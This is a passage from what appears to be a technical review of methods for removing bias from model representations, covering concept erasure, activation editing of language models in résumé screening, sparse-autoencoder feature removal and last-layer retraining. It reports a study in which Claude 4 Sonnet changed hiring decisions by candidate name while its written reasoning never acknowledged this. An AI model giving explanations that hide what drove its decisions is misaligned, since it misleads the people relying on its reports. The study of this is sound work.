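Overall guardedness requires this to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g1 must equal g0, and the detector's average score is the same for sick and healthy patients.

A detector that still works after LEACE must therefore score patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube. Suppose a pneumothorax raises the score by one point, with or without a tube. To give the two groups the same average score, the detector has to score patients with a tube 0.77 points lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. A patient with a pneumothorax and a tube then scores only 0.23 points above a patient with neither. For the same reason, LEACE marked down the group that really was better in the earlier hiring example.

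Fairness researchers already knew a version of this conflict. Overall guardedness is the linear counterpart of demographic parity, which requires the same pattern of decisions in every group. Guardedness within each class corresponds to equalised odds, which requires the same pattern only among people with the same true outcome. When the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no informative classifier can satisfy both criteria.

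Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. When the tube and the diagnosis are associated, a vector that is independent of the tube but still carries information about the diagnosis must reveal something about the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. This can also happen when the two are unrelated. Suppose half the patients have the condition and half have a tube, with no association between them. A vector that records only whether the two answers match is independent of the tube, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can use it to work out whether the patient has a tube.

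### Chest tubes and celebrity faces

TC-LEACE provides guardedness within each task class instead of overall, so it removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one. He and colleagues compared the two methods on the X-rays, using vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. All figures are AUROCs on new patients.

| Test | Original vectors | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
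| Detecting the tube from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, nonlinear detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE and TC-LEACE leak about equally among patients with the same diagnosis, and neither stops a nonlinear attacker. LEACE looks more protective in the first row because that row also includes what the diagnosis reveals. TC-LEACE avoids three quarters of the loss to the linear detector.

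The last two rows show that LEACE reduced linear detection most for patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube. The nonlinear detector lost only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the vectors, in a form that linear detectors couldn't use. The linear detector's losses followed the pattern the proof predicts. Its AUROC for separating patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube from patients who had neither fell from about 0.95 before erasure to 0.61 after. For patients with a pneumothorax but no tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

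SPLINCE didn't help. With retrained linear readouts, its results were within 0.009 of LEACE's, as expected, since both methods delete the same direction.

A third method did worse on this measure than no erasure. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube from the vector of every patient who has one. Much of that difference comes from the pneumothorax rather than the tube, so the subtraction gives patients with a tube a large, distinctive shift relative to others with the same diagnosis. In the three networks tested, it raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original vectors.

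To test how general these results are, He and colleagues used four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. One attribute in each pair was the task and the other was the attribute to hide. The strength of their association ranged from 0 to 0.68 across the pairs. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label recovered the hidden attribute with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage in place.

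In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, LEACE lowered the linear detectors' AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039 through its effect on comparisons between people with and without the hidden attribute. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, and across all 85 pairs its advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

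A developer can estimate the cost of LEACE before using it. Suppose a linear detector separates the task classes by Δ standard deviations within each group. For the comparisons that suffer most, the predicted AUROC falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to

Φ((1 − β)·Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 1.7 and β = 0.77, it falls from 0.89 to 0.61. A fuller version that covers both kinds of comparison between groups explained 92% to 96% of the variation in cost across the CelebA pairs. On the X-rays it overestimated the loss slightly, predicting 0.146 where the measured loss was 0.128.

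### Why a probe at chance proves little

Developers often check an erasure by training a probe on the erased vectors and confirming that it does no better than chance. If they use linear probes and the same data used to fit LEACE, a correct application of LEACE always passes, because equal group means force an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Passing therefore confirms only that the code applied the formula correctly. He and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.5 on the fitting data for every CelebA pair and every encoder. On new photographs, nonlinear attackers recovered the same attributes with average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, even without the task labels.

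A nonlinear probe on new data is a better test, but it can miss remaining information because it is hard to train. Akbari and colleagues transformed BERT's features with a single deep network instead of Obliviator's repeated steps. Neural-network probes then identified gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural-network probes also reached about 80%, so they had earlier missed information that was still in the features.

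They therefore test each erased representation with ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings) and report the highest accuracy. They also check whether a flexible network can fit the training examples. If it can't, the groups probably overlap, since a large network can usually memorise examples that differ. A network with five hidden layers had training accuracy close to chance by the end of Obliviator's erasure.

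An attack on the whole population can also miss conditional leakage. On the X-rays, an attacker with the LEACE vectors could identify the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, where chance is 0.5. Across all patients, the attack reached 0.804, while someone who knew only the diagnosis could reach 0.886. A hospital that compared just those last two numbers would wrongly conclude that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

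Finally, an attacker may be able to reverse the transformation. MiMiC, a method that shifts and rescales one group's representations to match another's, reduced the accuracy of toxicity probes on Qwen2.5-7B from 86.8% to 71.3%, about the accuracy achievable from the text's topic alone. After Simai and colleagues applied the inverse transformation, new probes reached 84.9%. LEACE has no inverse because it deletes a direction.

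He and colleagues recommend testing with nonlinear attackers within each task class, and reporting each class separately because an average can hide a leak in one class. This is difficult when some combinations of class and bias are rare. Each of their test sets had more than 3,000 X-rays of patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, but only 34 of patients with a tube and no pneumothorax.

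## Neutralising a bias inside a language model at run time

LEACE's guarantee is strongest when it edits one vector per input, just before a linear readout. A language model that screens résumés has no such place. It computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, the later layers are nonlinear, and a label such as "Black applicant" applies to the whole résumé rather than to any one token. Developers who want to correct a finished model therefore often use a simpler method, in which they find one concept direction per attribute and adjust the activations along it whenever the model runs, without changing the weights.

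### Three ways to edit an activation

Let u be the concept direction, scaled to length 1, so that h·u is the value of an activation h along it. The three common edits are

adding: h′ = h + α·u  
zeroing: h′ = h − (h·u)·u  
moving to the midpoint: h′ = h − (h·u − b)·u

Here α sets the strength of the push, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u. The third edit is called **affine concept editing**. All three edits change only the component along u.

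Suppose activations average 12 along u for men's names and 8 for women's, so b = 10. One résumé gives 11.5 with a man's name and 8.5 with a woman's.

| Edit | Man's name | Woman's name | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Adding, α = −2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving to the midpoint | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Adding a direction shifts both versions equally, so it can't close the gap at that layer. Zeroing and the midpoint edit both close it, but zeroing moves the activations by 8.5 to 11.5 units, while the midpoint edit moves them by only 1.5. The later layers learned to work with values near 10, and zero may lie far outside that range.

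In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report that in early trials, zeroing the race and gender directions was effective in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect the cause is Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations.

### A hiring audit with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks first showed that there was a bias to remove. They took 120 real résumés for IT jobs, left out nine very long ones in most runs, and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement that also warned against favouring disadvantaged groups.

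With nothing else in the prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The racial gap, averaged over the four instructions, was below two percentage points in each of the four open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from Meta's careers page. In Mistral, the average gap rose from about 2 points to almost 12, and it reached 15 under one of the instructions. Average gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points appeared in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

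Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, as Gao and colleagues found in most newer models. Deleting the passages that praise diversity from Meta's page left gaps of similar size, so those passages don't seem to explain the bias. A description of Palantir, for a job in Texas, also produced such gaps.

Small changes to the prompt made the gaps come and go. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap almost vanished in Gemini, though it still averaged about 4 points in GPT-4o. Adding a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% brought the gaps back to between 5 and 8 points. (The Claude model in these two tests was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results aren't directly comparable with the yes-or-no test.)

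Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written explanations. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason at greater length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never acknowledged this. It accepted one résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under "Todd Baker". Both explanations listed the candidate's military background and the résumé's format as concerns, but the one for Williams concluded that the skills were transferable, while the one for Baker concluded that the candidate was not in the top tier.

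### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

The remedy applies the midpoint edit at every layer and every token. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short synthetic scenarios from an earlier study, about decisions such as hiring and credit, instead of the résumés they would test on. At each layer they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. The division helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' general abilities.

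The table gives results for the prompts about Meta, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means that the model favoured Black candidates or women. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap, before and after (points) | Gender gap, before and after (points) | Acceptance rate, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% | −0.5 |
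| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 2.6, 0.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 6.8, 2.4 | 39.7%, 32.9% | −0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks report that, averaged over the four instructions, the gaps after the edit were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Gaps under single instructions could be larger. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, which nearly cancel in the average. Some of this is probably noise. Each instruction was tested on about 222 pairs, and if a tenth of them get different decisions, the standard error is about 2 points. The study is strong evidence that the edit removed gaps of ten points, but its results are too noisy to distinguish a remaining gap of half a point from one of two points.

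The changes in acceptance rates deserve more attention than the small MMLU losses. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of the bias, but this can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. It accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral's rates fell from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both. Moving activations to the midpoint between two groups evidently needn't move the acceptance rate to the midpoint between theirs. An employer using the edited Gemma model would interview many more people and might wrongly conclude that the applicants had improved. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

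A further test removed the names and signalled race through a college. The researchers added a line to each résumé saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The original models favoured the historically Black colleges by 2.4 to 7.6 points on average. After the edit, the average gaps were 0.3 to 2.2 points, and the largest favoured the mostly White colleges.

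Deleting names and pronouns, the usual way to anonymise a résumé, would have missed this bias. The race direction came from a separate dataset with no colleges in it, so its success is some evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to prestige or other differences between colleges. Moving the same activations along random directions would give better evidence, but the study doesn't report that control.

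### Instructing the model or removing the attribute

Karvonen and Marks distinguish between telling a model not to use demographic information and removing its ability to represent or process that information. They prefer removal because nobody can test an instruction against every combination of company, job and candidate, while a direction in the model's internal representations tends to keep its meaning from one prompt to the next.

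The experiment supports the practical advice, at least for these models, but their edit falls somewhere between the two approaches. The edited models still received the instructions, so the comparison is between an instruction alone and an instruction plus an edit. The edit also removes less than the word suggests. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u slightly away from the difference between the group means. If that difference is Δ, the means still differ after the edit by

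Δ − (Δ·u)·u

which is zero only if u and Δ are parallel. A linear probe could therefore probably still find race in the edited activations. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions rather than decodability, and they say that they aimed to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing either concept.

The edit shares the main drawback of erasure. In the earlier worked example, moving the group feature to ½ for everyone would leave the two-point error in the test score and remove the information needed to correct it. This is a minor concern for a name on a résumé. Access is a bigger obstacle, because editing activations requires the model's weights or an interface that exposes its internals. The researchers could therefore repair only the open models, although they could also audit the commercial ones.

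### Removing features that a person has inspected

A single direction may carry things that a developer wants to keep. Sparse autoencoders let the developer remove smaller pieces and look at each one first. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which has four steps:

1. Find the autoencoder features that causally affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
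2. Have a person examine each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The experiment used online biographies and a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. LEACE would be useless because the gender and profession labels split the training data identically, so erasing one would erase the other. Retraining methods that rebalance the groups would also fail, since there are no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to. In SHIFT, a person who knows what nursing involves supplies the extra information needed to tell gender from profession.

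The researchers found 67 features that mattered to the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
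|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by inspection | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by inspection worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data didn't bring the bias back, presumably because few gender features remained for it to learn from. The researchers also tried the method on single neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

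The gender column measures the classifier's answers, so it doesn't show whether gender is still encoded. The method also needs autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train, and it can't be used to inspect anything they fail to capture.

### Attributes spread over many features

SHIFT later became a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human inspector with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored each autoencoder by

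(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

On this scale, the original SHIFT experiment before retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Candidates for removal were chosen by multiplying a feature's alignment with the classifier's weights by the difference in its average activity between the two classes. Claude agreed only moderately with human ratings (a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to miss relevant features. This had a limited effect on the results, since scores with and without its judgments correlated at 0.81.

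The benchmark also showed that it is hard to choose how many features to remove. Karvonen and colleagues had to remove more in larger models before they could detect differences between autoencoders, and they know of no rule for the right number. Removing too few can have little effect. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pooled the features of eight autoencoders and removed the 20 most closely related to gender. A simple pool did worse than the comparison methods, possibly because it contained more than 20 similar gender features and the remaining ones still carried the signal. Training the autoencoders in sequence, so that each one learns what the previous ones missed, worked better. The GPT-2 name features described earlier were an even more extreme case of many features carrying the same signal.

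The opposite problem is a single feature that carries two kinds of information. In *FIND* (2020), an early study of this kind, people switched off features of small text classifiers by hand. Some features in an occupation classifier responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which contain both gender and occupation. In classifiers for abusive language, the researchers disabled an average of 12 of 30 features based on crowd workers' answers, and gender bias increased on both datasets. Disabling every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 of the 30, mostly reduced the bias, even though some of those features also detected abuse.

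A list of features to remove doesn't carry over from one autoencoder to another. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, note that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn quite different features. Their training method makes the features more consistent and raised benchmark scores throughout on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B it did slightly worse than ordinary training when few features were active at once. Researchers also still picked out the gender features by hand in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats the profession and gender test on three language models.

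Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, deal with a spread-out attribute by combining its features into one direction. Their select-and-project method first selects the k features whose activity differs most between the groups. It then trains a classifier to predict the attribute from those features, which gives each one a weight w. If e is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect a feature, the combined direction is

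v = Σ w·e, summed over the selected features  

The method then sets each activation's component along v to zero. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, whereas zeroing the autoencoder's features replaces the whole activation with an imperfect reconstruction.

They tested this on image vectors from CLIP rather than on a language model, using the CelebA photographs. They measured bias as how far the gender mix among retrieved images departed from the mix in the dataset, with 0 as the ideal. Zeroing the selected features lowered the bias from 0.114 to 0.061 but reduced the worst group's AUROC for recognising hair colour from 0.755 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. Projection lowered the bias further, to 0.035, with an AUROC of 0.629. A gentler version, which blends the feature directions before projecting, kept the AUROC at 0.752 but lowered the bias only to 0.079, less than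 half the reduction from full projection. Bărbălau and colleagues warn that the gentler version handles only attributes with two values, and that they didn't address whether reducing one bias might strengthen another.

### Steering towards a dialect

For some biases, the developer wants the model to respond more strongly to the attribute. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) studies how models continue text in a dialect that over 30 million people speak. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Removing information about the dialect from the model's representations wouldn't help a writer who wants the text to continue in that dialect. The model needs that information, just as it needs information about race in methods that add awareness of race instead of removing it.

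The researchers therefore used the first of the three edits. They started from 17,479 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gave a dialect direction v at each layer. To decide where to add it, they scrambled the dialect words in the input, restored the original activations at one layer at a time, and selected the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for matching dialect. At those layers they computed

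h′ = h + β·w·v

where w gives more weight to the layers with larger effects, and β sets the overall strength.

When choosing between two continuations of text in African American English, the unedited models picked the one in the same dialect 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this share by 18 to 24 percentage points in every model, compared with 6 to 12 for the best alternative, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA. After standard English, the share of matching choices stayed within 3 points of its original level, even though steering added the same vector regardless of the user's dialect. Three native speakers of African American English compared continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered one the better match for dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%, and they rated the steered ones as exaggerated less often.

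However, the correction is partial. After steering, the models matched the dialect 50% to 66% of the time, compared with about 50% if they ignored it. Steering also raised perplexity on standard English, by less than 5% in five models but by 19.4% in Phi-3.

### Cognitive biases and random directions

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove biases in reasoning, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or choosing whichever option comes first. They wrote pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and took the average difference v between the activations. They then subtracted α·v from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B while the models answered questions. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

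They also report that Llama kept almost all of its general ability, but they ran those 25 tests at an α of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Reducing Llama's biases as much as they report took an α of 1.6 to 3.0. They tested Qwen's general ability at an α of about 2 for two of the four families of bias, and its average scores fell by 19.0 and 10.8 points. In an early trial with ten questions, such as naming the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at an α of 0.5 and to zero at 1 and above.

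Their control experiment raises a more serious problem. They replaced the learned direction with 100 random directions of the same length, at an α of 1.5. Averaged over both models and all four families, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight comparisons, and random directions did slightly better in three of them. Huang and colleagues still argue that the learned directions capture something about bias, because they did better on average. The simpler explanation, which their appendix also considers, is that any large enough disturbance lowers the score, because a model too disrupted to answer properly will also give fewer answers that fit a biased pattern.

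This doubt applies less to the hiring study, because its edited models still scored well on MMLU and the remaining gaps were close to zero.

### Side effects on other behaviours

An edit that works can also change behaviours that nobody checked. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers added a direction for one behaviour at a time to the model's activations, at five strengths, and had another model rate the answers for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. They used about 128,000 answers for each of the three models.

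Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer. In a hiring or medical tool, this pattern alone could change how useful the answers are.

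Developers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two directions, assuming that directions at right angles don't interfere. Ong and colleagues found that such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the angle is the same whichever direction is steered, but the effects often differ. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. A direction at right angles to the one for refusing harmful requests can therefore still weaken refusals.

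Their alternative forecasts side effects from ordinary, unsteered answers. They train a probe r for each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer they plan to edit. The forecast effect of adding a direction v is then

(W·v)·r

For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, this method gave the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. The average effect of other edits on the same behaviour predicted size better, but finding that average requires running those edits. Even for the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably, the forecasts correlated with the measured effects at only 0.27 to 0.39, so they can help a developer decide what to test first but can't replace the tests. The study covered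 only edits that add a direction. The midpoint edit often moves activations less, so it may have fewer side effects.

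## Leaving the representation alone and changing what reads it

Editing a model's activations can disturb behaviours that nobody meant to change. A developer can instead leave the representation alone and change only the readout. This works well when the representation already contains usable core features, meaning those relevant to the task itself, but the readout gives them the wrong weights.

A small model shows how the weights go wrong. Let the label y and the biasing attribute a each be +1 or −1, and let them agree in a share ρ of the training data. The representation holds a itself and a core feature c, which equals y plus independent noise of variance σ². If the two classes are equally common and the noise is normal, the best logistic regression gives each input the score

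(2/σ²)·c + ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))·a

and predicts the class from its sign. With ρ = 0.95 and σ² = 0.5, the weights are 4 and 2.94. This readout is right 97.6% of the time overall, but only about 65% of the time when the attribute disagrees with the label. Now refit it on data in which the attribute and label agree half the time. The weight on a becomes ln 1 = 0, the weight on c stays at 4, and accuracy is 92% in every group. The overall loss is real, because in data like the training set the attribute does help to predict the label.

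Refitting the readout can also produce a correction that erasure would rule out. In the earlier worked example, the test scored group 1 two points too low, and a readout refitted on applicants of known quality would add those points back.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which applies this idea to a neural network:

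1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Freeze it and discard the last layer.
3. Build a small set in which the correlation is broken, by keeping every held-out example from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Run this set through the frozen network and fit a logistic regression to the resulting features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
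5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws, and use the average weights as the new last layer.

The balanced set can be small. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds validation images has 133 members, so a balanced set has 532. Once the features are stored, fitting takes minutes even for a large dataset.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image tasks and two text tasks. In CelebA, the rarest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" are associated with contradictions. In CivilComments, toxic comments mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do.

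| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Mean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

In 2022 these worst-group figures were close to the best available. GroupDRO, which used far more group labels, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Mean accuracy fell on all four datasets, as it did in the small model, because the researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the biased training data.

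In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the core features survive. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against plain grey, almost the same as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network could evidently tell the birds apart, but the background usually outweighed the bird in its predictions.

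The refit still needs some exceptions to learn from. Without any, DFR did worse than no fix in the tests by Roder and Schweighofer.

### Where the core features come from

Most of the networks in these experiments had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so their knowledge of birds might not have come from the biased data. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues checked this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by fitting a new last layer to networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. A standard ImageNet network reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, and 92.9% if it had also trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network, training on Waterbirds raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3%. A network that started from random weights reached only 56% after training on Waterbirds and having its last layer refitted. Waterbirds is therefore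 weak evidence that networks learn core features from biased data.

CelebA is better evidence, since a network trained on it from random weights reached 86% after refitting, compared with 88% when the network was first trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every mismatched image wrong. A new last layer could still distinguish coats from dresses in the lower half with high accuracy. It couldn't distinguish cars from trucks, which are harder to recognise, with high accuracy unless the digit didn't match the label in at least 1% of the training images.

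Izmailov and colleagues then tested whether training methods designed to resist bias produce better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with GroupDRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. Refitting the last layer of both models changed these figures to 90% and 91.1%, respectively. Across six datasets, no such method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. GroupDRO's benefit on these tasks seems to come mostly from the weights of the last layer, and refitting that layer after ordinary training takes far less compute.

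The choice of network mattered much more. Among 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, those with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The best results, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, came from a large modern image network trained in the ordinary way. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many networks as they trained, so learning a biased task doesn't always strengthen the encoding of the biasing attribute.

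Changing only the readout has a theoretical limit, because a readout can use only what the network has learned. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) found that networks learn core features well only when those features predict the label with less noise than the biasing attribute does. This condition holds in Waterbirds, where the bird predicts the label almost perfectly and the background predicts it only 95% of the time. The condition could easily fail in hiring, where past decisions may follow an applicant's university more closely than the applicant's skill. The network might then learn too little about skill for any readout to use.

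### Refitting without group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested last-layer retraining without labels for the biasing attribute. They retrained the last layer on held-out data, either without rebalancing it or with equal numbers of examples from each class, and compared the results with their own version of DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

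| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refitted, classes balanced in training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refitted, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refitted, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refitted, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes helps because it partly balances the groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, and about 3% once half the images show blond people. But men are still only 6% of the blond class, so gender remains a strong clue to hair colour. MultiNLI's classes are already the same size, so balancing them changes nothing.

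LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain they called a free lunch. They trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four datasets, this beat training on all the data, by up to 17 points, with no extra data or labels. The small model at the start of this section does not predict this gain, because both parts of the data have the same ρ, so refitting should return the same weight on the attribute.

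In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that retraining the last layer on held-out data helps small groups because of neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would determine where that point lies, and the last layer would fit it. Held-out examples don't collapse, so refitting the layer on them might produce the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can be fairer to small groups.

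Their tests gave evidence against each step of this explanation. The spread of features within a class, relative to the distance between classes, should approach zero, but it didn't, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layer was still some way from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also did not reliably predict its accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

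The researchers then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and the refitting data, keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting brought significant gains only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. On the original benchmarks, with no balancing at either stage, refitting on an equally skewed sample either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

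Much of the apparent gain from refitting came from a poor comparison. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing repeatedly from the rarer one. Training the whole network this way can badly damage worst-group accuracy, and refitting a single layer undoes the damage. On Waterbirds, the class-balanced refit had used validation images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. A few combinations of settings still beat every version of ordinary training, so the particular examples in the refitting set may matter too.

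A developer without group labels therefore needs another way to find the exceptions. LaBonte and colleagues picked held-out examples on which the finished network disagreed with a copy saved early in training. Fine-tuning the last layer on these examples raised worst-group accuracy to 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. The method needed class labels for as few as 20 examples, although the researchers still used some group labels to choose the settings.

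How the data is balanced also matters. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, found that repeating or upweighting rare examples often makes worst-group accuracy collapse, while discarding the surplus can throw away rare examples that the model needs. Discarding by group, as DFR does, avoids the second problem because it keeps all of the smallest group.

### When one feature carries both signals

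A readout can only reweight whole features. If one feature responds to both the bird and the water, any weight that keeps the bird signal also keeps the water signal.

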